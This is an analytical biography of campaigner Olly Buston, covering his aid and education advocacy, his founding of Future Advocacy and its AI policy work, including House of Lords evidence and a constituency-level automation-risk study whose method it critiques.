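# Olly Buston: from development campaigning to founding Future Advocacy

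## Campaigning on poverty, party politics and slavery before 2015

Olly Buston is a British campaigner and the founder and chief executive of Future Advocacy, a London organisation that has worked as a think tank, consultancy and campaigning agency. He is part of the history of British AI policy because Future Advocacy published *An Intelligent Future?* in 2016, a report on what governments could do to gain from artificial intelligence and limit its risks. He came to the subject after about fifteen years of work on schooling, aid and modern slavery, during which he also spent a year at Labour Party headquarters.

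In those years Buston worked in advocacy, the organised effort to change what governments or companies do through research, lobbying, media work and public campaigns. A charity's advocacy officers do this work rather than run schools or clinics. They find out who controls a decision and what that person has already promised, then keep reminding them of it.

Most accounts of this part of Buston's career are short biographies attached to articles and talks, the kind that authors and speakers usually supply themselves. These biographies disagree in places. Press reports, press releases and two Oxfam papers under his name provide more reliable evidence for some of his posts, but almost none for his last post in this period.

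### Oxfam

The Labour Party hired Buston in March 2012 and circulated a biography of him, which is the most useful account of his early career. The party news site LabourList printed it in *Labour’s New “Executive Board” and new roles for senior staffers* (2012). According to it, he got his first break at Walworth Road, the party's old headquarters in south London. He also worked as a policy adviser at Haringey Council, and as a parliamentary officer and senior advocacy officer at Oxfam. Labour gave no dates for these jobs.

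The Oxfam papers help date Buston's posts. In *Achieving Universal Primary Education*, a four-page briefing for parliamentarians, Buston and Culey (2000) described a world education forum due in Dakar that April as the chance to start a concrete programme for getting every child into primary school by 2015. The briefing's audience is consistent with his parliamentary post. By April 2003 he was writing for Oxfam International, the confederation of national Oxfams, which had opened an advocacy office in Washington in 1995 to influence the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

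Buston wrote Oxfam's *Fast track or slow trickle?* (2003) for the spring meetings of those two institutions. It was about the Education for All Fast Track Initiative, an agreement rich and poor countries had made a year earlier. Donors would cover the remaining cost for any government that produced a credible plan for universal primary schooling and put more of its own money into it. Donors had invited eighteen countries to apply and had approved ten plans. The first seven countries needed $430 million over three years to put 3.9 million children into school, or about $110 a child. Donors had found less than half of the $430 million, and much of that was repackaged from older promises.

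Buston began with Adiatou Issaka, a 12-year-old in rural Niger who lived 500 metres from a school but spent about six hours a day pounding millet, because the school's single straw classroom already held 59 pupils. He then turned to Niger's education plan, which was $67 million short, and to the G7 governments, which together gave basic education $639 million a year, or three cents in every dollar of aid. He put the extra need at $10 billion to $14 billion. He answered the donors' usual excuse, that poor countries could not absorb more money, by quoting a British government paper that said many of them could. His demands were easy to check because he asked each donor to announce exactly how much it would give each of the ten countries over the next three years.

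Donors were slow to act. The World Bank's Development Committee had asked for a progress report for its next meeting, in Dubai, and the Global Campaign for Education, a coalition that worked with Oxfam, responded with a "No-progress Report", which Oxfam lists among its publications. Oxfam's *Rescuing Education for All* (2010) described rising enrolment and put the number of children out of school at 72 million, compared with 115 million in Buston's paper. Oxfam credited better aid and political commitment in developing countries, but still wanted the initiative reformed. It is unclear how much any single campaign contributed to the improvement.

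His rank at Oxfam is less certain than his work there. Board Agenda's 2016 author profile, *Olly Buston*, lists him as a senior advocacy officer in Washington, which matches Labour's description. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, described him more grandly in its speaker profile, *Olly Buston*, as having "led Oxfam International's global education campaign". These descriptions could both be true, since a senior officer could run a campaign, but the leadership claim has only one source, probably Buston himself, while the officer title has two. He left Oxfam between April 2003 and the end of 2005.

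### Make Poverty History

Make Poverty History was the British coalition that pressed the G8, the group of eight large economies, for debt relief, more and better aid, and fairer trade. Britain was to chair the G8 in 2005, so the campaigners could lobby the host government. Indymedia UK (2005), an activist news site critical of the campaign, traced it to informal meetings that Oxfam began in late 2003. The coalition was the British arm of an international alliance led by Oxfam International, ActionAid and DATA, an Africa lobby group that the singer Bono helped set up. Buston worked for Oxfam International and then for DATA, so he was close to the campaign.

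In Big Issue's *Whatever happened to Make Poverty History?*, Adrian Lovett, who ran campaigns for Oxfam in Britain, recalled how the campaign began. He and colleagues at other large charities wrote to the prime minister, Tony Blair, about the coming Gleneagles summit. Blair replied that he wanted to concentrate on girls' education, which was close to Buston's subject. The charities thought that too narrow and told him they would campaign for more. An episode of the BBC sitcom *The Vicar of Dibley* launched the campaign to the public on New Year's Day 2005. Nelson Mandela spoke to 22,000 people in Trafalgar Square that February, and more than 225,000 marched in Edinburgh just before the summit. In its own review, which Jersey's parliament holds as *Make Poverty History*, the coalition counted over 540 member organisations and reported that 87% of the British public had heard of the campaign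 within six months.

At Gleneagles, the G8 leaders promised an extra $48 billion a year in aid by 2010, along with debt cancellation. Some campaigners thought this was too little, especially on trade, where they saw no real change in policy.

In 2016, Board Agenda called Buston "a key architect" of the campaign, and the National Farmers' Union repeated the phrase in a later biography, *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*. Labour had said more modestly in 2012 that he "helped build" it. The Big Issue article names Lovett and the screenwriter Richard Curtis but not Buston. That omission proves little, because the article relies heavily on an interview with Lovett, and a coalition of 540 organisations could have had many architects. But no source independent of Buston puts him among the leaders, so the evidence supports only the claim that he helped build the campaign.

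### DATA and ONE

DATA (Debt, AIDS, Trade, Africa) began in 2002 and its sister campaign, ONE, in 2004. They merged in 2008 under the name ONE, according to the World Economic Forum's profile of their co-founder, *Jamie C. Drummond*.

Buston's later biographies describe him as a director of ONE for seven years. Labour's version, "ONE/DATA from 2005-2011", is more accurate because he worked for DATA for roughly the first half of that time. A news report carried by Playfuls (2007) quotes him in February 2007 as DATA's European director, complaining that the G7 finance ministers were "looking the other way" on aid to Africa.

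The end date is harder to establish. The Org's *Adrian Lovett* lists Lovett at ONE from August 2011, as Europe executive director and interim chief executive, but doesn't give separate dates for the two jobs. If he took the Europe post straight away, Buston served at most six years and seven months. But in March 2012 LabourList's *Labour’s new Executive Directors* still called Buston the European director of ONE. That was an early report based on what the site was hearing, and the biography Labour issued soon afterwards is more reliable. "Seven years" seems to be rounded up from 2005 to 2011. What Buston did between leaving ONE and joining Labour is unclear.

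Buston's work at ONE is the best documented of his career before 2015. The group's main tool was the DATA Report, an annual scorecard that measured each G8 country against its Gleneagles promises. According to The Irish Times article *Bono and Geldof accuse G8 states of breaking aid promises to Africa*, the 2007 edition found Britain and Japan on track, France $1.5 billion short for the year, and Italy the worst offender after cutting its aid by 30%. Buston's role was to use such figures to put pressure on particular governments. When the French parliament debated a flat aid budget in late 2008, he and Bono issued a joint statement, ONE's *Proposed aid budget deeply damaging for Africa and for France*. In it, Buston listed President Sarkozy's pledges and said it was hard to see how the budget could meet any of them.

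When Italy hosted the G8 in July 2009, it had delivered 3% of the extra aid it had promised Africa. The singer Bob Geldof, an adviser to ONE, interviewed the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, for the newspaper *La Stampa* and asked him where his credibility was. Berlusconi apologised and proposed a new timetable, under which Italy would reach its 2010 aid target in 2015. Buston responded in ONE's *Keep Africa aid promises and act now to stem hunger, G8 told* that "apologies and timetables don't deliver food to the hungry", and asked for a decree changing the government's spending plans.

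Early in 2010 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development projected that Africa would get only about $12 billion of the $25 billion annual increase in aid envisaged at Gleneagles. ONE's *Africa worst hit by failed aid promises* listed Italy, France and Germany as the main causes of the gap. Britain kept its commitment. ONE had lobbied all four countries, so their different records probably had more to do with domestic politics than with the campaigning.

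That same year, the press criticised ONE's own finances. Massie's *Spectator* post *Adventures in Charity* passed on figures from ONE's American tax filing for 2008, which showed that it had received almost $15 million in donations, spent more than $8 million on salaries and given $184,732 to three charities. Reporters also made fun of the press kits that ONE had sent to American newspapers, which included leather notebooks, bags of coffee and giant cookies. Buston responded for ONE, saying "We are an advocacy and campaigning organisation," in a report that the Indian newspaper DNA carried as *Bono's charity accused of spending more on wages than good causes* (2013).

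He made the case at more length in a letter to the news site The First Post, which a U2 fan blog preserved as *Bono's ONE campaign we do not waste* (2010). He wrote that ONE did not raise money from the general public and that a few philanthropists on its board provided nearly all its funding. It had almost 120 staff in seven places, from Brussels to Nigeria, and two million members who lent their names to its campaigns. Salaries at such an organisation pay for the campaigning itself. He pointed to results such as debt relief for Haiti after its earthquake and an American law requiring oil companies to disclose payments to officials. He conceded that the press kits had been a mistake.

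The defence is sound, since a lobbying group that gave its money away could not pay anyone to lobby. But it means ONE has to show policy results, and Buston's letter contains only ONE's own claims that it "helped" with Haiti and played "an important role" in the oil law. Many other groups pushed for both.

### The Labour Party

Labour had lost office in 2010, and by early 2012 its leader, Ed Miliband, and its general secretary, Iain McNicol, were reorganising the headquarters. A management review proposed six executive directors. LabourList's *NEC Report* (2012), written by a member of the party's National Executive Committee, records that the party advertised the posts and held interviews for five of them. Buston became executive director for members and supporters. According to the left-wing blog Left Futures, his job description covered recruiting and engaging members, relations with trade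 unions and socialist societies, and youth and students. He was the only one of the six directors Labour announced who came from outside the party's staff.

The new board was criticised. Left Futures saw it as an attempt by the leader's office to take over the party machine, since three of the directors already worked for Miliband. Ann Black, another member of the National Executive Committee, wrote on Grassroots Labour that colleagues had objected to an all-white board with only one woman among its six directors. The criticism was not aimed at Buston, whom Left Futures described rather warmly as an advocate for people "at the sharp end of global poverty".

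In March 2013 McNicol told staff that Buston was leaving after a year for "an exciting new challenge elsewhere", which he did not name. According to his email, reproduced in LabourList's *Labour Party’s Executive Director for Members moves on*, membership had been falling when Buston arrived and was now "increasing at a healthy rate". McNicol also credited him with leading a transformation of the party's digital work, including big improvements in the content and reach of its social media, and helping to make online fundraising more professional.

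This is a manager's farewell message to a departing colleague's workmates, and such messages are usually kind. McNicol gave no membership figures or fundraising totals, and a party in opposition can also gain members because the government is unpopular. The comments on digital work deserve more trust because they are more specific. McNicol recalled that Buston had championed outside digital expertise and had argued "from day one" for more investment, and people don't usually invent such details for a leaving note. They show what Buston pushed for, but not how well it worked.

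Of his later biographies, the ITU profile mentions his year at Labour, but those from Board Agenda and the NFU leave it out. He may prefer not to advertise a partisan job because he lobbies governments of every party, but that is a guess.

### Walk Free

Walk Free campaigns to end modern slavery, which includes forced labour and human trafficking. Altiorem's online library entry *Walk Free* says that the Australian business figures Andrew and Nicola Forrest founded the group, and that it combines research with approaches to political, business and religious leaders. Walk Free's *Who we are* describes pushing for new laws in key countries and working with businesses and faith groups. This model is close to ONE's, with rich founders, a research arm and efforts to persuade powerful people.

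Buston's time at Walk Free is the least well documented part of the record. The ITU profile describes him as having "run" the movement, Board Agenda calls him its director, and the NFU calls him "a Director", which could mean one of several. All three are biographies of the kind people supply about themselves, and no news report or statement from the time confirms any of them. His dates there can only be inferred. The biography that Labour issued in March 2012 does not mention Walk Free, so he probably joined after leaving the party in March 2013 and left before he set up Future Advocacy in the mid-2010s. Walk Free may have been the "new challenge" in McNicol's email. It is not known what he did there or what came of it.

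### How he worked by 2015

Buston's surviving statements show his methods only for his years at Oxfam and ONE. He tied his demands to the dates of meetings that brought decision-makers together and drew journalists, such as the Dakar forum, the World Bank's spring meetings and a G8 summit. He preferred holding governments to existing promises over asking for new ones, and in the 2003 Oxfam paper he told donors that they faced a "reputational risk" if they kept stalling. He also broke global totals down by country so that each minister had a specific figure to answer for.

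He also enlisted better-known people to support his campaigns. The Berlusconi interview ran in a special Africa edition of *La Stampa* edited by Geldof, with contributors including Kofi Annan and Sophia Loren. ONE followed it with a video address by Archbishop Desmond Tutu at two U2 concerts in Milan. Buston usually gave the politicians he targeted a chance to save face. He said Sarkozy had "shown great vision" and that a decree on aid might yet prove Berlusconi "a serious leader after all". The closest his work had come to technology was Labour's social media and online fundraising.

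## Founding Future Advocacy and turning to AI policy, 2015 to 2017

Buston has not publicly explained why he turned to artificial intelligence. He wrote about it for company directors in December 2016 and gave evidence on it to Parliament in November 2017. Both times he explained why AI mattered without saying how he came to work on it. His biographies list his posts but give no reasons for his moves. He brought his old campaigning methods to the new work, but that doesn't explain why he chose AI.

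### The founding of Future Advocacy

The firmest date for the new organisation is 1 December 2016. *Company Overview for FUTURE ADVOCACY LTD (10507174)*, from Companies House, the official register of British companies, gives that date for a private limited company of the same name with its office at Bolt Court in the City of London. The overview lists no directors or owners, so only the name, city and type of business connect the company with Buston, but they make the match very likely.

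Future Advocacy was probably operating before it was incorporated. On 13 December 2016, twelve days after the incorporation, Buston was already promoting its "new report" on AI, which included an opinion poll. Research of that kind takes months, though exactly how many is unclear. According to the NFU biography, written for a conference in 2022, he had done seven years of policy work for the television chef Jamie Oliver, which would take his client work back to about 2015. Future Advocacy claims nine years of research on AI on one of its pages, but the page is undated, so the starting year is unknown. The evidence only supports dating the founding to the mid-2010s.

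Future Advocacy is legally an ordinary business, whose owners can take profits out of it, whereas many British think tanks are charities. Board Agenda's profile of Buston called it a "think tank and consultancy" in 2016, and he introduced it to Parliament in 2017 simply as a think tank. Its Companies House entry classes it under public relations and communications, though that entry dates from 2023 or later and may reflect what the business had become. Future Advocacy's *Consultant*, a recruitment page, describes it as a "non-partisan advocacy agency" and lists Oliver's company among its clients.

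No source names anyone besides Buston who worked at Future Advocacy in these years, or anyone who paid for its AI research. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,108 adults for the organisation in the autumn of 2017, and client fees or a grant could have covered the cost. Because Buston was asking the government to invest in AI, readers would want to know if a technology company had funded him, but there is no sign that one had.

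### *An Intelligent Future?*

Buston wrote the report *An Intelligent Future?* and set out its main concerns and recommendations in a December 2016 article for Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors. The full text of the report was not available.

He began by arguing that AI might have a deeper effect than the industrial revolution, and in less time. He attributed the recent excitement to machine learning, in which programs improve with experience, and gave the example of Google DeepMind systems that had learned to play Atari video games and the board game Go. He expected progress to continue because companies, governments and militaries were investing heavily, and data and computing power kept growing.

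He was more careful about jobs. Pessimists thought machines would take over routine mental work as well as the physical work they already did, leaving little for people. Optimists answered that technology had always created jobs nobody had imagined, such as the hundreds of social media jobs listed on any recruitment website. Buston took neither side and relied on a point he thought both accepted, that the change would be unusually fast and affect some places and groups more than others. He expected driverless vehicles to displace many professional drivers eventually. By his count, Britain had about a million call centre jobs, in areas that had already lost their industries, and most of them could disappear once the software was good enough.

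This is a better argument than a forecast of mass unemployment, because it holds even if the optimists are right about the total. But one of his supporting figures is poor. He repeated, without giving a source, an estimate that 65% of primary school children would work in jobs that did not yet exist.

Future Advocacy's main recommendation followed from the argument about uneven effects. It wanted the government to commission research into which jobs were most at risk, by sector, geography, age group and gender, and then prepare a strategy of retraining, job creation, and financial and psychological support. It made sense to do the research first, since ministers cannot target retraining until they know which towns need it. Future Advocacy also wanted schools to foster creativity, caring and adaptability alongside teaching science and mathematics, and adults to learn how to direct their own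 learning throughout their lives. The following year it did some of the research itself, estimating the risk for each parliamentary constituency.

Buston also worried about automated decisions that nobody could inspect. Even the scientists who write a machine-learning program often cannot tell how it reached a result, and outsiders cannot test it if the data are private. His example was the software that American courts used to predict reoffending. It wrongly flagged black people at about twice the rate of white people, and intellectual property law protected it from scrutiny. He expected businesses would have to explain such decisions in terms people could understand.

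His last concern was personal data. He called consent forms a farce in which the customer doesn't read the contract and the company knows it. He proposed a "New Deal On Data" between citizens, businesses and governments, and told directors that it would serve their interests too, because public distrust could turn into opposition to AI.

The article left out the report's section on military AI. *An intelligent future?*, a short notice by the Stop Killer Robots coalition, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, mentions that section and a British survey in which 50% of respondents supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The notice doesn't give the wording of the question or the share who opposed a ban, so it is hard to judge how firm that support was.

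*An Intelligent Future?* may have discussed catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of machines more capable than themselves, but neither Buston's article nor the coalition's notice mentions it. Buston warned directors that people tend to underestimate the long-term effects of technology because they expect linear progress, when it is more likely to be exponential. But the effects he went on to discuss were economic and social.

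A week later, on 20 December, Share Radio broadcast *UK Think-tank Future Advocacy's founder Olly Buston discusses the possibility of robots* (2016), an interview with him about machines replacing people at work.

His connection with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is less clear. The ITU profile calls *An Intelligent Future?* "recent", so the profile probably dates from late 2016 or 2017, but it doesn't mention an event, talk or role. He may have spoken at the ITU's first AI for Good summit, held in Geneva in June 2017, but the profile alone doesn't prove that he did.

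### Evidence to the House of Lords

Buston's evidence to the House of Lords is much better documented, because UK Parliament published a verbatim transcript. The Lords had set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to consider the technology's economic, ethical and social effects. On 14 November the committee questioned Buston with Henrietta Moore, director of the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London, and Richard Susskind, a technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice who had co-written a book with his son on the future of the professions.

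Buston praised the government's recent AI review for its ideas on how to benefit from the technology, but he thought neither the government nor any political party had done enough for the people, families and regions that stood to lose from it.

Viscount Ridley, a science writer and Conservative peer on the committee, doubted that this wave of automation would be any worse than earlier ones. He said people had been issuing "bloodcurdling warnings" about automation since the threshing machine. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted that computers in factories would bring an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty", and a commission had told President Johnson much the same in 1964. Yet automation had increased employment throughout the period, Ridley said.

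Susskind replied that new jobs would certainly appear, but machines would take those too. He expected people to change jobs in the 2020s rather than lose them, and to have far less work in the 2030s or 2040s, as machines came to match human reasoning and dexterity. Moore expected many new jobs and thought the more worrying question was what society would do with the extra wealth.

Buston thought Ridley was too dismissive of the harm done by earlier automation. He suggested that fascism, communism and the Second World War were arguably, to some extent, the result of inequalities that the Industrial Revolution had created. Ridley interrupted to ask what had been fair about the eighteenth century. Buston said he was no historian of that century, but perhaps industry had disrupted an equilibrium, if not a fair one. He conceded that this "may be quite a weak answer."

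Buston claimed that industry had created the great inequalities, but he had no evidence that the society before it was more equal. He also traced three major political upheavals to a single cause. He didn't need any of this history to answer Ridley, who was talking about the total number of jobs over a long period. Workers in a particular town can suffer for years while the national total grows, and Buston made that case when he returned to the present. Many of the constituencies with the most jobs at risk were in the north and the Midlands and had already been through industrial decline, so automation could damage them again even if the country as a whole became richer. He also suggested, again without evidence, that the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election might partly be reactions to automation.

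Buston thought machines could do more of the work and leave people free to flourish, but that British society was not organised to bring this about. He told the peers that "the path of least resistance is probably greater inequality", along with higher unemployment and damaged communities. He thought avoiding this would take a huge political effort.

### His proposals to the committee

The Bishop of Oxford, who had spent most of his life among northern communities recovering from the loss of mining and steel, asked what the country should do now to prepare. Buston said that capital used to supply the infrastructure while labour did the work, but robots and software are capital that does the work itself. This is a problem for a state that relies on taxing wages. He told the committee that income tax was the second-biggest source of revenue and that it discouraged firms from hiring. It was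 actually the biggest, which if anything strengthens his argument. He had no replacement to offer. He saw Bill Gates's call for a robot tax only as a way to start a conversation, since most automation is software, which can't be counted. Later in the session he asked the government to consider different tax models.

He was warmer about universal basic income, a regular payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. He welcomed trials and mentioned Fife in Scotland, but he thought most people also get a sense of purpose from their jobs, which a payment would not replace. Susskind objected that ownership of data, software and machines would concentrate wealth in very few hands, and that a basic income and "a little bit of tax on a robot" did not begin to deal with this. Moore suggested a sovereign wealth fund, or a local equivalent, that would pay people a dividend from the robots'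 output. Both were addressing who owns the capital, a problem that Buston's own account of the economy had raised but his proposals mostly did not address.

Ridley then asked what might slow companies down in adopting AI. Buston cited poor data and low wages, since a firm gains less from automating when labour is cheap. He also called on the government to invest heavily in AI through its industrial strategy, to support economic growth and improve health and education services. He said universities and technology companies would need to keep attracting the best people from abroad after Brexit.

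This is in tension with his warnings, because public money that speeds up AI could also bring forward the job losses he feared, and workers would then need help sooner. Buston wanted both the funding and the help, and said it was "definitely not too early" to start on the help. He asked for more research on which regions and industries would suffer most, regional plans for investment and support, and basic income pilots.

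He was equally sure that schools were not preparing children for this future. He wanted a White Paper, a document setting out the British government's plans before it legislates, on adapting the education system. In the short term it should promote science, technology, engineering and mathematics, especially among girls, because men dominated the technology sector. In the longer term schools should develop creativity, empathy, interpersonal skills and dexterity, since jobs that needed them would probably "remain human for longest". Pupils would also need resilience to cope with a volatile job market. He argued that all this had to start early because it is very hard to teach a 44-year-old to be creative.

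Susskind had already cast doubt on part of that plan. He told the committee that computers could recognise human emotions, would probably outperform people at it, and could learn suitable ways to respond. If so, empathy would protect workers for less time than Buston hoped, though resilience would still be worth having.

Buston made the "New Deal" of his article more specific on data. By default, he said, people gave companies their data "for eternity", and their friends' data too. He wanted them to consent for a specific period and function. He acknowledged that endless requests for permission would be "horrifically time-consuming", so the plan depended heavily on software assistants, still in development, that he hoped would handle them. He also thought that tighter control might make companies compete on the quality of their algorithms rather than on how much data they held.

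For the last question, Lord Holmes asked each witness for a single recommendation. Susskind wanted a minister for AI, and Moore wanted attention to how the benefits were shared. Buston supported both ideas and added his education White Paper. He said that members of the House of Commons had mentioned AI only 19 times in the previous year, and that even this was a record.

### What the committee took up

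Five months later the House of Lords committee published its conclusions in *AI in the UK* (2018). The report drew on Future Advocacy repeatedly, citing the constituency study, a YouGov poll and the organisation's written evidence. It included Future Advocacy's example of the consultancy Accenture, which had automated 17,000 jobs without anyone losing their job. It also included the organisation's warning that trials of semi-automated lorries posed a risk to an industry with 2.2 million employees.

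Several of the committee's recommendations resemble Buston's. It saw an urgent need to keep assessing how AI was developing in Britain and to prepare policy responses. It backed adult retraining and wanted industry to match the government's funding. It warned ministers not to expand computing lessons at the expense of the arts and humanities, which teach creative skills. It also asked for more visas for people with AI skills. It thought regulators might have to prohibit opaque systems in sensitive areas, which went further than Buston had in his article.

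Buston can't take much of the credit for these. Research Councils UK, IBM, Amnesty International and others also argued for retraining or lifelong learning, and the government had announced a National Retraining Scheme in its autumn 2017 Budget, before the committee reported. Other witnesses also made the case for the arts.

His more distinctive ideas did less well. The House of Lords committee did not include a White Paper in its recommendations on schools. Its summary of its data proposals named data portability, which lets people move their data between companies, and data trusts, which would manage data sharing on agreed terms, but did not mention consent that expires. The committee counted Future Advocacy among the witnesses who were interested in basic income and supported pilots, and recorded that others had reservations.

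The report's chapter on jobs also includes Ridley's history, recounting Wiener's warning and the American commission of 1964 as examples of earlier alarm. The committee still concluded that AI would put both blue-collar and white-collar jobs at risk in the coming decades.

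## Forecasting automation by constituency, and how the forecasts have fared

In October 2017, a month before Buston appeared at the House of Lords, Future Advocacy published *The Impact of AI in UK Constituencies*, its own attempt at the research he had asked the government to commission. The study estimated the share of jobs in each parliamentary constituency at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. A job is at high risk if, according to a forecasting model, machines will probably be able to do it by then, though employers may still decide to keep the worker.

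### How the estimates worked

Future Advocacy combined the mix of industries in each constituency with estimates by the consultancy PwC of how automatable each industry was, as McCall (2017) explained in *These Are The Areas That Are Most At Risk From Job Automation*. It did not study any local workplaces. Pick, Chowdhury and Buston (2020) set out the steps when they updated the study in *Automation and Britain's New Political Landscape*. For each constituency, they took the number of employees in each industry from a government survey of businesses, multiplied it by PwC's high-risk percentage for that industry, and added up the results. They then divided the sum by the constituency's total number of jobs to get the percentage of its jobs at high risk of automation.

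The industry percentages came from PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), in which Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth tried to explain why two earlier studies disagreed. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne had asked machine-learning experts to label a sample of occupations as automatable or not, then used an algorithm to estimate the probability of automation for every occupation. They put 47% of American jobs and about 35% of British ones at high risk. In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Using a survey of what individual workers did, they put 10% of British jobs at high risk.

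PwC analysed the same survey with its own algorithm, which also took account of workers' education and training, and arrived at 30%. All three teams counted a job as high risk if its probability of automation was 70% or more. Berriman and Hawksworth thought that the 2016 method had put too many jobs in the middle of the range. They may have been right, but if Future Advocacy had used the 2016 estimates, its national figure would have been about a third as high.

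An invented example shows the arithmetic. The two towns in the table are imaginary and have 10,000 jobs each, but the percentages are PwC's.

| Industry | High-risk rate | Jobs in Town A | At high risk | Jobs in Town B | At high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and storage | 56.4% | 3,000 | 1,692 | 500 | 282 |
| Manufacturing | 46.4% | 1,000 | 464 | 500 | 232 |
| Wholesale and retail | 44.0% | 2,000 | 880 | 2,000 | 880 |
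| Health and social work | 17.0% | 2,000 | 340 | 4,000 | 680 |
| Education | 8.5% | 2,000 | 170 | 3,000 | 255 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 3,546 (35.5%) | 10,000 | 2,329 (23.3%) |

Under this method, the scores of two places differ only if their mix of industries differs. Retail adds 880 jobs to both totals, even if Town A's retail workers pack boxes and Town B's are buyers at a head office. If Town B had Town A's mix of industries, it would also score 35.5%, whatever its workers' skills or wages.

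That is a serious limitation, because PwC found that education made the biggest difference to an individual worker's risk, with 46% of workers with GCSEs or less at high risk, compared with 12% of graduates. Pick and colleagues admitted that industry mix might not be the most important factor in some places, citing Japan. Its industries resemble Britain's, but PwC put only 21% of Japanese jobs at high risk, partly because shop workers there spend more of their time on management. If risk within the same industry can differ that much between countries, it can presumably differ between London and Grimsby too.

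### What the 2017 study found

The estimated share of jobs at high risk of automation ranged from 21.8% in Edinburgh South to 39.3% in Hayes and Harlington, the west London seat of Labour's shadow chancellor John McDonnell. The Week's *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030* gave the number of workers in Hayes and Harlington as 92,150, which would mean about 36,000 jobs at high risk. Buston attributed the high share there to Heathrow Airport, which is in the constituency and attracts warehousing and driving jobs.

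The highest- and lowest-ranked seats only partly fit Buston's account of a threat to the north and the Midlands. Crawley, which has Gatwick Airport, came second, and Brentford and Isleworth, close to Heathrow, was also in the top five. Liverpool West Derby and Wirral West, both in the north-west of England, were among the five lowest. McCall noted that the safest seats had many people working in education and healthcare, industries to which PwC had given some of its lowest rates. This could make a northern town with a large hospital look safer than a prosperous southern one with an airport.

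The study covered the 632 constituencies in England, Scotland and Wales. It left out Northern Ireland's 18 seats because the business survey has no figures for them. The Week reported that the study covered all 650 constituencies, but Tech Monitor, a technology news site, described it as a study of England, Scotland and Wales, which Pick and colleagues later confirmed.

Future Advocacy published the estimates alongside a YouGov poll it had commissioned. *The Impact of AI in Welsh Constituencies* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2018) reports that YouGov surveyed British adults from 29 September to 2 October 2017, and that only 7% worried that AI would replace their current job, while 28% worried about jobs in their local area. Future Advocacy took this to mean that the public was too relaxed. But a sample of all adults normally includes pensioners and others with no job to lose,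 and people who disbelieved such an uncertain forecast were not necessarily complacent.

Some newspapers turned the estimates into predictions. Rochdale Online's *Workers in Rochdale are at high risk of seeing their jobs automated* (2017) told readers that AI would be doing at least 30% of local workers' jobs by 2030. In *Watch out Deeside the robots are coming* (2017), a north Wales news site reported that robots and computers would perform up to 37% of local jobs. PwC had warned against exactly this reading. Cost, law and regulation would prevent some of the automation that was technically possible, Berriman and Hawksworth wrote, and new jobs elsewhere could outweigh the losses. Future Advocacy was partly to blame for the confusion, since it had subtitled the study *Where Will Automation Hit Hardest?*

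The local figures attracted attention that a national figure might not have. In April 2018 Future Advocacy presented its Welsh results at an event whose hosts included PwC, the employers' group CBI and the Future Generations Commissioner, who promotes long-term thinking in Welsh public services. The director of CBI Wales promised to send every Welsh member of parliament and assembly member the figure for their constituency. Buston had used the same technique at ONE. Matthew Fenech, an AI research and advocacy consultant at Future Advocacy, spoke for the organisation. He had probably worked on the original study too, since a footnote in the 2020 update mentions advice the House of Commons Library gave an "MF" in September 2017.

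### The argument over method in the House of Lords

When Buston gave evidence that November, Lord Levene asked him and his fellow witnesses how robust such predictions were. Their replies, under question 97 in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, amount to a short debate about whether the constituency study was worth doing.

Richard Susskind said there was "no evidence from the future" and called many predictions of job losses "entirely unreliable". Researchers usually list the tasks in today's jobs and ask which ones a machine could copy. Susskind thought this was the wrong question, because technology often solves the underlying problem in another way. He had earlier told the committee that patients want health rather than surgeons, and that medicine might one day do without cutting people open. A study of how well robots could perform a surgeon's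 tasks would miss that change.

Henrietta Moore largely agreed with Susskind and called the predictions "evidence light", but she still wanted to use them. She said the country had to prepare with the information it had, and an industrial strategy had to deal with particular places. She singled out Buston's work as important for that reason.

Buston accepted that everyone was "feeling our way". He thought Susskind's question about building a different society was more interesting, but said it would mean little to a 55-year-old lorry driver in Texas who wanted to know what would happen to his job. He also volunteered that his local figures were less reliable than national ones, since a constituency might have only about 50,000 jobs and the samples were smaller. He said it would be "meaningless to stop" at the finding about Hayes and Harlington, and that the next step was to ask local employers,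 who decided whether to hire people or buy machines, if the estimate made sense.

This was a reasonable defence of the study as a way to start local discussions, but it did not answer Susskind, whose criticism applied to the PwC percentages and so to every constituency figure that Future Advocacy derived from them. Sample size, which Buston raised, was also the lesser problem. Even with a perfect count of Heathrow's workers, he would not have known whether their jobs were easier or harder to automate than similar jobs elsewhere. Employers could have told him this in interviews, so his proposed next step was the best part of his answer. Apart from the Welsh event, it is unclear how many such discussions took place.

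### The 2020 update

Future Advocacy repeated the exercise in February 2020, two months after the Conservatives won a general election by taking seats that Labour had held for decades. The new government had promised to "level up" the poorer regions. Pick and colleagues combined business survey figures for 2018 with the same PwC percentages and focused on 24 of these "red wall" constituencies. They estimated that 32% of jobs there were at high risk by the early 2030s, compared with 27% (about 8 million jobs) nationally.

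LabourList's *32% of jobs in 'red wall' seats at risk of automation* gave the national figure as 30%, which is PwC's estimate for the whole United Kingdom. The report's own figure of 27% looks slightly low, because Pick and colleagues also divided the constituencies into six groups by size of settlement, and the group averages ranged from 27.2% in the biggest cities to 29.7% in medium-sized towns. They may have calculated the two sets of averages differently. They made a clearer mistake in their healthcare figures, describing 66,000 of 3.9 million jobs as 17%, when the correct number is about 660,000.

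The highest-ranked seat was now Heywood and Middleton in Greater Manchester, at 39%. It is easy to confuse with Hayes and Harlington, which has a similar name and had almost the same percentage in 2017, but the report clearly identifies Heywood and Middleton. Its profile of the seat lists 6,000 people working in transport, 5,000 in manufacturing and 3,500 in retail, a mix that would produce a high score under the method.

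Heywood and Middleton was not among the top five in 2017, so its estimate then was no higher than 36.8%. Since PwC's percentages had not changed, the rise must have come from the employment figures. New warehouses could have opened, or the survey could have counted a small area differently. A place could therefore move to the top of the table within three years without any change in what machines were expected to do.

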